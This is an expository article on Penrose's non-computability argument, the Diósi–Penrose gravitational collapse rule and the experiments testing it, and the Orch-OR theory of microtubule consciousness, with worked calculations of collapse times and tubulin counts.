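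One weak point in Penrose's argument is the move from ideal mathematicians to real brains. A real mathematician answers a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and for any finite list of answers there is a program that prints it. Penrose asks how people could approach a non-computable ideal if they were computers, but computers can approach such ideals too. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, yet a computer can find more and more of the programs that stop by running more programs for longer.

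Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, leaves aside how mathematicians think and questions Penrose's inference to new physics. According to Penrose, Maudlin objects that a person's total behaviour is finite, so some program could reproduce it and no observation could show that it was non-computable. Penrose answers that finite data can support a physical theory, as they do in astronomy, and that a stored list of replies is not a rival explanation. For a conversation of 50 questions, each chosen from 100 possibilities, the list would need about 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and whoever compiled it would already have to know the right answers. This argument rules out the list, but not a compact program that reasons well. Penrose accepts that no experiment could directly show nature to be non-computable. Physicists would first have to find a non-computable theory and then confirm it in other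 ways, much as they came to regard classical physics as deterministic.

Collapse may also not be the only possible source of non-computable physics. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) notes that the equations for fluid flow, and for several bodies attracting one another, generally have solutions that no computer can calculate. Non-computable mathematics therefore already occurs in classical models, and Penrose needs a reason to think that none of it matters physically. The equations do not prove that real fluids are non-computable, because they treat a fluid as continuous and real fluids consist of molecules.

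The most serious difficulty is that Gödel's method applies to more than algorithms. Suppose the new physics gave the brain an "oracle", an imaginary device that can always determine whether an ordinary program will stop. The proof about program A can be repeated for programs that use the oracle, and it yields a truth that these programs cannot certify but that, by Penrose's reasoning, mathematicians could know. He accepts this and infers that the missing theory must go beyond oracles of this kind and a long series of stronger ones. It is then hard to see how any precisely stated theory of the mind, even a non-computable one, could survive the argument. A defender could say that people would be unable to recognise the theory as a description of themselves, but Penrose finds that reply far-fetched when computationalists give it.

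### Conscious computers

Penrose holds that awareness comes from physical action that no computer can even simulate. On this view, an ordinary computer cannot be conscious whatever program it runs, although a machine that used the right kind of collapse might be. In 1996 he also expected that searching questions would reveal a computer's lack of understanding. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Results like this make it much harder to argue from people's success in mathematics that their brains must do something non-computable. They do not show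 whether the computer was conscious, or settle whether one algorithm could capture everything that mathematicians can know, because a computer can prove a famous theorem and still be subject to Gödel's limit.

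## Can gravity collapse a superposition, and what do the tests show?

Penrose looks to gravity for the missing law of collapse. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, mass curves the spacetime around it. An object in a superposition of two places should therefore put spacetime into a superposition of two slightly different shapes. Penrose argues that this superposition is unstable and collapses sooner when the object is heavier or the two places are further apart. The physicist Lajos Diósi had reached the same estimate of the superposition's lifetime by a different route in the 1980s, so physicists call this estimate the Diósi–Penrose rule.

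### Two masses, two spacetimes

Quantum theory describes how a state changes with time, which requires a definition of what it means for time to pass at a fixed place. Each of the two spacetimes has its own definition. But general relativity provides no exact way to match the points of one spacetime with the points of another, so, as *Causality as a guiding principle for physics beyond General Relativity* (2025) explains, the passage of time is ill-defined for the superposition as a whole. Energy in quantum theory is tied to change over time, and Penrose infers that the superposition's energy is uncertain too. He compares it to an unstable atomic nucleus, which decays faster the more uncertain its energy is. By the same relation, the superposition should last on average about

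τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Diósi (2021), in *On the conjectured gravity-related collapse rate E_Δ/ħ of massive quantum superpositions*, sets out how Penrose arrives at E_G. At each point in space, take the difference between the accelerations that a falling object would have in the two gravitational fields. Squaring this difference and adding it up over all space gives a quantity proportional to the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions:

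E_G = (G/2) ∬ [ρ₁(x) − ρ₂(x)] [ρ₁(y) − ρ₂(y)] / |x − y| d³x d³y

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the mass densities in the two alternatives. If two copies of a rigid object sat in exactly the same place and attracted each other only by gravity, E_G would be the energy needed to pull one copy away to the second position. Some physicists use a version of E_G that is 8π times as large, which makes every lifetime about 25 times shorter. The worked examples below use the smaller version.

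*Does gravity induce wavefunction collapse?* (2013) argues that the comparison with a nucleus fails because a nucleus decays within a single spacetime, where time is well defined. If a superposition of spacetimes is ill-defined, a theory has to define it before anyone can tell whether it decays. Most research on quantum gravity tries to do this by applying quantum theory to gravity, which might make such superpositions legitimate. Penrose's 2014 paper *On the Gravitization of Quantum Mechanics 1* argues that the case for changing quantum theory to suit gravity is at least as strong. His reasoning gives a reason to expect collapse and an estimate of when it would happen, but it does not derive collapse from established physics.

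### One electron and one crystal

If an electron's mass is spread over a distance R of about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the size of an atom, and it is in a superposition of two places much further apart than that, E_G is about Gm²/R, or 5.5 × 10⁻⁶¹ joules. The superposition would then last about 2 × 10²⁶ seconds, or six billion billion years. Hameroff and Penrose say only that collapse would take "thousands of years or more". Either way, gravity would not noticeably affect the electron's superposition.

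Their other example is a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide, displaced by about the diameter of an atomic nucleus, which they expect to collapse after some seconds or perhaps minutes. If the crystal is germanium, it has a mass of 5.3 × 10⁻¹² kilograms, about 44 trillion atoms, and nuclei roughly 10⁻¹⁴ metres across. If its mass were spread evenly, the two copies would overlap almost completely, and the energy needed to pull them apart would be like that of a very weak spring, ½Mω²d², where M is the mass, d the displacement and ω² = 4πGρ/3. The superposition would then last more than 8,000 years.

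But nearly all the mass is in the nuclei. If each nucleus is a sharp-edged ball, the displacement moves it completely clear of its copy, which takes far more energy, and the lifetime falls to about 0.02 seconds. In cold germanium, though, thermal and quantum motion spreads each nucleus's position over about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, 500 times the displacement. If that spread counts as the size of the mass, the lifetime is about two years.

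| How the mass is resolved | E_G (joules) | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the crystal | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 8,400 years |
| Each nucleus spread over 5 × 10⁻¹² metres | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴² | 2 years |
| Each nucleus a sharp ball | 6.0 × 10⁻³³ | 0.02 seconds |

Hameroff and Penrose's estimate lies between the last two rows. They say the calculation must include both the nuclei and the spread in their positions, but with a spread of this size the crystal's superposition would last for years, or for a month with the larger version of E_G.

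*Gravity-related wave function collapse* (Diósi, 2013) argues that the spread in the nuclei's positions should make no difference. Displacing the crystal moves every nucleus by the same amount, wherever it is, so the calculation should use sharp nuclei first and average over their positions afterwards. Diósi estimates that sharp nuclei shorten the lifetime by a factor of about 10¹², without which the effect might remain too slow to detect.

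No version of the theory can treat particles as points, because E_G would then be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly. The theory therefore needs a minimum distance, R₀, over which mass is spread. Penrose sets R₀ equal to the spread of the nuclei, which can be calculated for each material. Diósi has also treated R₀ as an unknown constant for experiments to measure.

### Why matter should glow

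Diósi reached the rule by asking how precisely falling objects can measure a gravitational field. A light object's motion is too uncertain, and a heavy one disturbs the field with its own gravity. Even the best compromise leaves some uncertainty in the measured field, which Diósi treats as a real random fluctuation in gravity. These fluctuations affect the two alternatives differently and so destroy the superposition at the rate the rule gives.

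Unlike Penrose, Diósi turned this idea into a full equation for how matter behaves. In his equation, the fluctuations constantly jostle all particles, including those not in a superposition. Jostled electric charges emit radiation, so ordinary matter should glow very faintly in X-rays and gamma rays. Experimenters can therefore test the equation by looking for this glow, without putting anything heavy into a superposition. Halving R₀ makes the predicted glow eight times as strong.

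Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead cuts cosmic rays by a factor of nearly a million. Their detector was a germanium crystal, 8 centimetres in both width and length, inside layers of copper and lead. The predicted radiation would come from both the germanium and the surrounding metal. The team collected data for about 62 days and simulated the radiation expected from traces of radioactivity in the equipment.

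They counted 576 photons between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts, 70 more than the 506 the simulation predicted. By their formula, Penrose's value of R₀ for germanium, 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would have added about 144,000. They concluded with 95 per cent probability that R₀ is greater than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. A value at that limit would add about 114 photons, so the bound does not rule out collapse as the source of the 70 extra photons.

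Two later searches raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, convert all three results to the same version of E_G:

| Search | Material and exposure | Photon energies (thousand electronvolts) | R₀ must exceed (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, copper and lead, 62 days | 1,000–3,800 | 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
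| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022, corrected 2023 | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 19–100 | 0.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 1–140 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

XENONnT, a dark-matter detector also at Gran Sasso, has 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon in its sensitive volume. At the low energies it covers, the radiation from an atom's electrons partly cancels the radiation from its nucleus. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) reports the first such search to allow for this cancellation. The team found no significant excess in data from July to November 2021 and has more data to analyse.

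The new limit is 90 times Penrose's value for germanium. It is larger than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a germanium crystal, so in Diósi's standard theory the crystal's mass is effectively smooth and the 10-micrometre cube's superposition would last thousands of years. For Orch-OR, a larger R₀ means more tubulin has to take part for a collapse to happen in the same time.

### What survives

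The 2021 experiment excluded Diósi's equation with Penrose's value of R₀, according to Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and other members of the 2021 team. Diósi's equation with a larger R₀ is still possible, and the experiment did not test the rule τ ≈ ħ/E_G itself. Summaries often overstate the result. Donadi and colleagues themselves wrote that it ruled out Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation", and Gassab and colleagues describe Diósi's prediction of radiation as refuted.

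However, Donadi and colleagues had a reason for the combination. They derived Diósi's equation from the rule and one further assumption, that collapse happens at random times, like radioactive decay. In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose had described collapse in just this way and had said that the calculation should include the spread of the nuclei. The result therefore counts against the theory as they then presented it, and Penrose needs a different account of how collapse happens.

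Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, proposes a form of collapse that would not heat matter. He accepts that the experiment appears to rule out models in which collapse does cause heating. He starts from relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. If a body in two places suddenly collapsed to one of them, some observers could find that it had vanished from one place while it might still vanish from the other. To avoid this, Penrose supposes that the final position has been the classical reality ever since the superposition began. Until the collapse, the other alternative persists in a "quantum reality" that nobody can fully observe. The body's classical path then has no sudden jump, so nothing heats up. However, the collapse then seems to affect what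 was real before it happened.

This explains why the detectors detected nothing, but it removes the side effect that made the theory easy to test. Penrose gives no equation for the process, but *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) presents a gravitational collapse model without jostling or radiation, so the absence of radiation does not rule out gravity as a cause of collapse.

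Diósi's equation assumes that gravity fluctuates equally strongly at all frequencies. A theory with weaker fluctuations at high frequencies would predict fewer energetic photons, so it might also survive the photon tests. *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026) calculates the effect for continuous spontaneous localization, the collapse theory whose mathematics Chalmers and McQueen borrowed. If the fluctuations die out above about 10¹² cycles per second, XENONnT's limit on that theory becomes more than 10¹⁴ times weaker. Curceanu and colleagues say that anyone who changes the fluctuations must specify them exactly and check the result against experiments at lower frequencies. Measurements of unexplained heating depend less on the assumption about frequencies, but they set a lower limit on R₀ of only about 0.046 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which does not exclude Penrose's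 value.

R₀ can't be arbitrarily large, because the theory is supposed to explain why people never see everyday objects in two places. Figurato, Dirindin and colleagues (2024), in *On the effectiveness of the collapse in the Diósi-Penrose model*, asked whether the smallest visible objects would collapse within 0.01 seconds, about the time resolution of the eye. Even with the larger version of E_G, a sheet of carbon one atom thick and 25 micrometres wide would take about three seconds, whatever the value of R₀. A sheet ten times as wide would collapse in time if R₀ were below about a tenth of a millimetre. They treated this as a reasonable upper limit on R₀, but admitted that it is partly arbitrary. They estimated that radiation searches would have to become 10¹⁸ times more sensitive to reach this limit, so these searches alone are unlikely to settle the matter.

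### Heavy particles in two places

A direct test would put a heavy object into a superposition and check whether it collapses in the predicted time. The heaviest particles to show interference so far are sodium clusters at the University of Vienna. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) used clusters of more than 7,000 atoms, about 8 nanometres wide, with an average mass of 172 kilodaltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). That is over one and a half times the mass of a tubulin dimer, the building block of microtubules, which is about 110 kilodaltons.

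The clusters flew at 160 metres per second through three gratings made of ultraviolet laser light, spaced almost a metre apart. The first grating confined each cluster to a narrow region. Its wavefunction then spread to more than ten times the cluster's width, and the second grating split and recombined the parts. As the team moved the third grating sideways, the number of clusters that got through rose and fell in a regular pattern. Particles on ordinary paths can produce a similar pattern, so the team also varied the laser power of the second grating. The contrast of the pattern changed as quantum theory predicted and clearly differed from the classical prediction.

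This result shows that a mass like tubulin's does not by itself prevent a superposition. It shows little about tubulin in a living cell, because the clusters came from a source at 77 kelvin (−196 °C) and flew through a near-perfect vacuum. It also does not test the Diósi–Penrose rule. For a cluster in two well-separated places, the rule gives a lifetime of about 13 years if the nuclei are treated as sharp-edged balls and about 2,000 years if the mass is spread smoothly. The flight between the gratings lasts 0.012 seconds, which is at least 30 billion times shorter than either lifetime.

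The team also saw patterns with clusters of 400 to 1,000 kilodaltons, but at those masses the quantum and classical predictions are too similar to tell apart. Slowing the clusters to about 25 metres per second would make the predictions distinguishable. *Reflections on future problems in cluster science* (2026) says that methods to prepare, control and detect particles between 100 and 100,000 kilodaltons still need development. Pedalino and colleagues think a vertical version of the apparatus could eventually handle 100 times the mass for 100 times as long. By the same calculation, even that would fall short by a factor of several million.

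Other experiments have used much heavier objects, but their superpositions involved tiny displacements or lasted a very short time. Pedalino and colleagues mention a vibrating crystal with an effective mass of 16 micrograms in a superposition of two motions only 10⁻¹⁸ metres apart, a ten-thousandth of the width of a germanium nucleus. Donadi and colleagues describe vibrations in diamond that involved about 10¹⁶ atoms and a separation of 10⁻¹¹ metres, but lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds.

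In 2003, Penrose and three colleagues proposed using a photon to push a tiny mirror into a superposition of two positions. Donadi and colleagues put the mirror's mass at about 10⁻¹² kilograms and its predicted lifetime at 0.002 to 0.013 seconds. Nobody has yet isolated such a mirror well enough from heat and vibration to carry out the test. *Testing collapse models by placing an interferometer mirror into a quantum superposition* (2025) suggests a new version that would use single photons inside the apparatus to measure how fast the superposition decays. For small displacements, E_G grows with the square of the distance, so moving the mirror twice as far would make it collapse four times as fast. But the predicted time for a small displacement also depends on R₀, so if the mirror failed to collapse within that time, the reason might only be that R₀ was larger than expected.

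A levitated bead could avoid this problem if experimenters separated its two copies by more than the bead's width. Most of E_G then comes from the attraction between the two whole copies, and the details of the nuclei hardly affect it as long as R₀ is much smaller than the bead. The rule gives a lifetime of about 14 hours for a glass bead 0.1 micrometres wide and roughly half a second for one 1 micrometre wide. Physicists have cooled levitated nanoparticles to their lowest quantum state, but the larger bead would be about four million times as heavy as a Vienna cluster. Experimenters would have to keep it in two places, more than a micrometre apart, for about 40 times as long as those clusters were in flight.

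Penrose has also worked with the physicists Richard Howl and Ivette Fuentes on tests with a Bose–Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms share one quantum state. Each atom is spread through the whole cloud, which again makes the details of its nucleus unimportant. For a billion caesium atoms in a cloud 0.2 millimetres wide, the rule gives a collapse time of about 45 minutes, provided that the superposition is between the whole cloud being in one place and the whole cloud being in the other. A cloud in which each atom is separately in two places is easier to make, but its two mass distributions are nearly identical, so E_G is far smaller.

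## How does Orch-OR say that a conscious moment comes about?

Orch-OR combines Penrose's rule for how gravity collapses the wavefunction with Hameroff's ideas about microtubules. Penrose and Hameroff propose that tubulin molecules in thousands of neurons enter one shared superposition, which grows until it collapses after a time of about ħ/E_G. They identify this collapse with a moment of experience. Since the 1990s they have changed their account of what moves inside the tubulin and of how long a collapse takes.

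### Why microtubules?

Hameroff recounts in *Orch OR* that he became interested in microtubules in the early 1970s, when he was a medical student studying cell division in a cancer laboratory. Microtubules separate a dividing cell's chromosomes so precisely that he wondered whether they process information. He became an anesthesiologist, and in the 1980s he and several physicists modelled microtubules as molecular computers. Then someone asked him how this computation would explain consciousness. Hameroff had no answer, and the questioner told him to read *The Emperor's New Mind*.

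Penrose had suggested in that book that the brain carries out something like a quantum computation, which ends in a non-computable collapse. He knew of no part of the brain that could do this and had not yet come across microtubules. The two men met and began to work together in the early 1990s.

In *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, from the mid-1990s, Hameroff and Penrose listed six properties that a suitable structure should have. It should be common, important to how neurons work, regular like a crystal, able to be isolated from its surroundings for a time, linked to quantum events and suited to processing information. They argued that microtubules have all six, while membranes, synapses and DNA have only some. The first three properties are ordinary cell biology, but the other three are hypotheses about microtubules, so the list shows why Hameroff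 and Penrose chose microtubules but gives little support for that choice.

New Scientist (2024) points out that all complex cells contain microtubules, so the theory must also explain why those in neurons would be special. Tubulin consists of two similar halves, alpha and beta, each about 4 nanometres long. Tubulins stack end to end in columns, and usually 13 columns side by side form the wall of a microtubule. Each tubulin touches six others, and paths from neighbour to neighbour wind around the tube in helices. In most cells, microtubules constantly grow and fall apart, but neurons do not divide, so theirs can last much longer. Microtubules in an axon are long and all point the same way, whereas those in the dendrites and cell body are short and point both ways, and other proteins link them into networks. Hameroff and Penrose place consciousness in the dendrites and cell body because a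 neuron combines its inputs there before it fires.

In the early computer models, each tubulin was in one of two states, depending on which half held a mobile electron. The electrical forces from its six neighbours determined its next state. Hameroff (2014) compares these models to cellular automata, grids of simple units that can compute by reacting to their neighbours. If the tubulins switched every 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹¹ seconds, patterns moved along the simulated tube at 8 to 800 metres per second. A neuron with a billion tubulins, each switching 10 million times a second, could perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, as many as a conventional estimate gives for the whole brain. Microtubules could do this if tubulins followed the model's rules, which the simulations assume.

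### One cycle

A drawing that people can see either as a vase or as two faces illustrates the proposed process. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that the brain holds both possibilities in superposition until a collapse selects one. A cycle would run roughly as follows:

1. Signals from the eyes reach synapses on the dendrites of neurons in the visual cortex. Calcium enters and activates an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to particular tubulins, which sets a starting pattern. During this phase the microtubules behave classically.
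2. The microtubules become isolated from their surroundings. Their tubulins enter superpositions and become entangled, which means that one wavefunction describes them all and none has a complete state of its own. Patterns for "vase" and "faces" now coexist.
3. The superposition evolves by the Schrödinger equation, in what Hameroff and Penrose regard as a quantum computation and identify with preconscious processing. It spreads to more tubulins and more neurons. E_G therefore grows, and the expected time to collapse gets shorter.
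4. The whole superposition collapses at once. One pattern remains, say "vase", and the person has a moment of seeing a vase.
5. The pattern affects whether the neurons fire, and the next cycle begins.

The cycle might repeat about 40 times a second. This rate falls within the gamma rhythm, electrical activity at 30 to 90 cycles per second that Hameroff and Penrose call the best measurable correlate of consciousness. The word "orchestrated" refers to the proteins attached to the microtubules. In the 1990s version, these proteins hold certain tubulins still, as a finger on a violin string fixes one point, and so influence which patterns can form.

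Hameroff and Penrose have no equation for the non-computable law they think may influence the selection in step 4, so the theory does not predict whether the person will see the vase or the faces.

Step 5 is also sketchy. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings from awake animals in which the voltage needed to make a neuron fire varied from one spike to the next, and they suggest that microtubules might be responsible. They do not explain how a pattern of tubulin states would shift this threshold, and ordinary channel noise and the neuron's recent activity could also shift it. They also suggest that microtubules guide the motor proteins that carry supplies to synapses. This could matter for memory, but motor proteins typically move about a micrometre per second, which is too slow to affect the spike at the end of a cycle. In 25 milliseconds, one would travel about the length of three tubulins.

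### Counting the tubulins

Fixing the time to collapse also fixes how much matter has to take part. Hameroff and Penrose assume that the two alternatives differ by tiny shifts of atomic nuclei, and they treat all the nuclei in tubulin as carbon. A carbon nucleus has a mass m of 2.0 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and they take its radius r to be 2.5 femtometres (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres). If its two copies are fully separated, its contribution to E_G is about

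Gm²/r ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ joules

A collapse after 25 milliseconds requires

E_G ≈ ħ/τ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules

Dividing the second number by the first gives about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,200 carbon atoms, so this is about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. Hameroff and Penrose give 2 × 10¹⁰, apparently because they scaled up their earlier estimate for a collapse after 500 milliseconds, which they had rounded down to 10⁹. A collapse 20 times as fast needs 20 times as many tubulins. They assume that a neuron contains a billion tubulins and that 0.1 per cent of them take part. That is a million per neuron, so the superposition must extend over 20,000 neurons. Several neuroscientists have proposed that the groups of neurons behind a thought or perception number between 10,000 and 100,000, and this figure is within that range.

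The match depends heavily on the assumptions. In the 1990s Hameroff and Penrose used a measured figure of 10 million tubulins per neuron, a hundredth of the figure they used later. With the earlier figure and the same 0.1 per cent share of tubulins, a conscious moment would involve two million neurons. That share is also a guess, and adjusting it could give almost any number of neurons.

The treatment of the nuclei is also generous. McQueen (2023) notes in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* that Hameroff and Penrose use 2.5 femtometres both for the radius of the nucleus and for the distance it moves. A ball that moves by only one radius still overlaps its old position. The formula for overlapping spheres in their 1990s paper gives 0.32 Gm²/r for this case, which would triple the number of tubulins required.

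Some other figures in the 2014 paper do not fit its formula. In reply to the objection that gravity is far too weak to affect a protein, Hameroff and Penrose put E_G for the same 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins at about 10⁻²⁹ joules. That is more than 2,000 times the value of ħ/τ for 25 milliseconds, and it would make the superposition collapse in about 10 microseconds. Their reply does not depend on this number, because they say that E_G is an uncertainty in energy that sets how long the superposition lasts and does not have to move any molecule.

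They also link E_G to the intensity of experience. More tubulin means a faster collapse, so the 80-cycle rhythm recorded in some Tibetan meditators would involve more of the brain than the 40-cycle rhythm, and perhaps a more intense experience. They first say that it would take twice as much brain, then correct this to √2 times as much because E_G depends on the square of the mass. That correction applies to a body that moves by more than its own width. The first figure was right, because nuclei that each move a few femtometres contribute to E_G separately, as in the sum above.

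### What moves?

In the 1990s version, tubulin changed shape as an electron moved from one side of a water-repelling pocket to the other, and this shifted the protein's mass by about 0.2 nanometres. Laura McKemmish and colleagues later objected that driving such changes throughout the brain would take too much energy and release too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, and wrote that their early descriptions and illustrations had been unintentionally misleading.

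The two states of a tubulin are now electric dipoles, which arise when the electrons in part of a molecule shift to one side. These electrons belong to aromatic rings, flat rings of atoms over which electrons spread out. Hameroff et al. (2002) described possible pathways for electrons through these rings and argued that the pathways line up with the helices in the microtubule wall. In the 2014 version, the basic unit of the quantum computation is therefore a whole helical path of dipoles rather than a single protein. McKemmish and colleagues pointed out that the electrons in a single benzene ring are already spread evenly around it, so the ring has no second state to switch to. Hameroff and Penrose accept this too, and reply that their theory has always required at least two rings that influence each other.

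Moving only electrons avoids the heat, but it displaces very little mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that if an electron shifts by a nanometre, a nearby carbon nucleus moves by a few femtometres. But their calculation includes every nucleus in the protein. By their count, tubulin has 32 of these rings, which contain only about 200 carbon atoms. If only those nuclei moved, a conscious moment would require more than 40 times as many tubulins.

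Hameroff and Penrose now prefer magnetic dipoles, which depend on the spin of electrons or perhaps of nuclei. Nuclear spins can stay isolated from their surroundings for a long time, which would help with decoherence. But E_G depends entirely on moved mass, and flipping a spin moves hardly any. Hameroff and Penrose say only that the effect of spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear". Until they show that spins move nuclei far enough, the tubulin count does not apply to the version they favour. *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013) concluded that the revised theory was not scientifically justified.

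### Beats

A collapse time of 25 milliseconds has two drawbacks. The superposition has to survive that long in warm tissue, which the next section examines. The collapses also wouldn't keep a regular rhythm, because in the 2014 account they come at random and τ is only the average time a superposition lasts. Even if E_G stayed constant, about one superposition in ten would collapse within a tenth of τ. Hameroff and Penrose admit that such irregular events could hardly produce a steady 40 cycles per second.

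They therefore suggested that the rhythm is a beat, like the slow throbbing of two notes that are almost in tune. In quantum theory, a state of definite energy E oscillates at a frequency f = E/h, where h is Planck's constant. If a system is in an equal superposition of two such states, its probability of being in one of two locations can vary as

½[1 + cos 2π(f₁ − f₂)t]

The ammonia molecule does this when it turns from up to down and back, because its states of definite energy, "plus" and "minus", differ slightly in energy. For the brain, Hameroff and Penrose give the example of frequencies of 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, which differ by 40 cycles per second.

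They combine this with a new collapse rule. If the two states differ in energy, the system collapses to an ordinary, classical oscillation between them, rather than to one location, and the timing of that oscillation becomes definite. The collapse could then take as little as 10⁻⁸ seconds, while conscious moments followed the slow beat. They call the idea tentative.

This reduces the time the superposition has to survive by a factor of 2.5 million and increases the number of tubulins needed by the same factor, to 5 × 10¹⁶. If 0.1 per cent of the tubulins in each neuron took part, that would require 50 billion neurons, around half the brain. Hameroff and Penrose instead give a billion neurons, or one per cent of the brain, and 10¹⁸ tubulins. That is every tubulin in those neurons, and 20 times as many as their formula requires.

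The proposed times also conflict. Hameroff and Penrose require the collapse to take much longer than one fast oscillation, but at 10 megahertz an oscillation takes 10⁻⁷ seconds, ten times as long as the collapse. A state that lasts only 10⁻⁸ seconds also has a frequency uncertain by about 16 megahertz, so a difference of 40 hertz would have no clear meaning. The classical oscillation would somehow have to hold its frequency to within a few parts in a million after the superposition that produced it had collapsed.

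Hameroff and Penrose compare many such superpositions to violinists who play the same note without being in phase. This raises a further difficulty, because oscillations with random phases mostly cancel. At an electrode on the scalp, a million of them together would be only about a thousand times as strong as one. The gamma rhythm that the theory is meant to explain, by contrast, involves groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls together.

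### A recount after Gran Sasso

The Gran Sasso search for radiation from collapse set a lower limit on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads each particle's mass. The tubulin count depends on R₀, and in 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Lajos Diósi and three members of the Gran Sasso team recalculated it with R₀ at that limit. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes the two cases they considered.

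In the first case, the nuclei move by about their own width. That limit for R₀ is about 20,000 times the radius of a carbon nucleus, so the two copies of each nucleus overlap almost completely and contribute very little to E_G. According to McQueen, a collapse in 25 milliseconds would then require 4 × 10²³ tubulins, which would weigh about 70 kilograms. The whole brain has about 10²⁰. McQueen's number corresponds to the larger of the two versions of E_G in use. With the smaller version, which Hameroff and Penrose used, the number of tubulins would be 25 times as large.

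In the second case, each tubulin is in two places about 3 nanometres apart, roughly the size of the protein. The value of R₀ then matters much less, and about 10¹² tubulins would be enough. If 0.1 per cent of each neuron's tubulins took part, a million neurons would supply them. That number is not impossible, but Derakhshani and colleagues note that no laboratory has come close to producing such a superposition. This case would also bring back the large protein movements that Hameroff and Penrose had given up.

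| Version | What moves, and how far | Time to collapse | Tubulins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hameroff and Penrose, 1990s | Whole protein, 0.2 nanometres | 500 milliseconds | 10⁹ |
| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014 | Nuclei, 2.5 femtometres | 25 milliseconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Hameroff and Penrose, 2014, with beats | Nuclei, 2.5 femtometres | 10⁻⁸ seconds | 10¹⁸ (5 × 10¹⁶ by their formula) |
| Derakhshani and colleagues, 2022 | Nuclei, about their own width | 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10²³ |
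| Derakhshani and colleagues, 2022 | Whole protein, about 3 nanometres | 25 milliseconds | 10¹² |

*At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation*, a summary by CREF, the Rome research centre where one of the team works, says the team found Orch-OR "highly implausible" in every case they analysed. This conclusion applies only to Orch-OR combined with the simplest model of gravitational collapse. The team planned to repeat the analysis with a model that conserves energy.

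According to McQueen, Penrose replies that the experiment never tested his kind of collapse, which works backwards in time and so jolts nothing. McQueen accepts that the experiment rules out a variant of Orch-OR but says nobody had advocated that variant. He adds that Hameroff and Penrose have since replaced 25 milliseconds with a range of times.

This answer addresses the radiation but not the problem with the number of tubulins. The original figure holds only if nuclei are treated as balls with no spread in their positions, but Hameroff and Penrose themselves wanted to include that spread in E_G. If nuclei in tubulin are spread out as much as those in cold germanium, a collapse in 25 milliseconds takes at least 3 × 10²⁰ tubulins, three times the number in the brain.

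### Two kinds of lattice

The helical paths also depend on how the columns of a microtubule line up. In an A-lattice, the alpha half of each tubulin sits beside the beta half of its neighbour in the next column. In a B-lattice, alpha sits beside alpha and beta beside beta, except along one seam, where alpha sits beside beta. Only the A-lattice has the unbroken helices, repeating every 5 and 8 tubulins, that Hameroff and Penrose consider best for quantum computing. In 1998 Hameroff predicted that the microtubules in cortical dendrites would mostly have A-lattices.

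Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that analyses of microtubules from whole mouse brains found mostly B-lattices. They reply that these microtubules have several seams, so about a third of each is arranged like an A-lattice, and that other studies found mixtures of the two lattices. They also cite preliminary evidence from the physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay that microtubules can switch between them. They add that A-lattices might be rare or brief, and that Orch-OR might even work with B-lattices, though less efficiently.

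The reply about seams is weak, because a helix that goes all the way around a tube crosses every boundary between columns. If four of the 13 boundaries are of the A type, the helix still crosses nine of the B type. Rarity is a better defence, since the 25-millisecond version needs only one tubulin in a thousand. But this defence does not help the version with beats, which would need at least 5 per cent of the tubulin in a billion neurons. It also changes the prediction from "mostly A-lattice" to "some A-lattice, some of the time", which is much harder to refute.

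### From one neuron to the next

The superposition has to extend over many neurons because separate superpositions do not combine to produce a faster collapse. If 20,000 neurons each had a million tubulins in superposition but the neurons were not entangled, each neuron's superposition would collapse on its own, after an average of 500 seconds. For a collapse every 25 milliseconds, all the tubulins have to share one quantum state.

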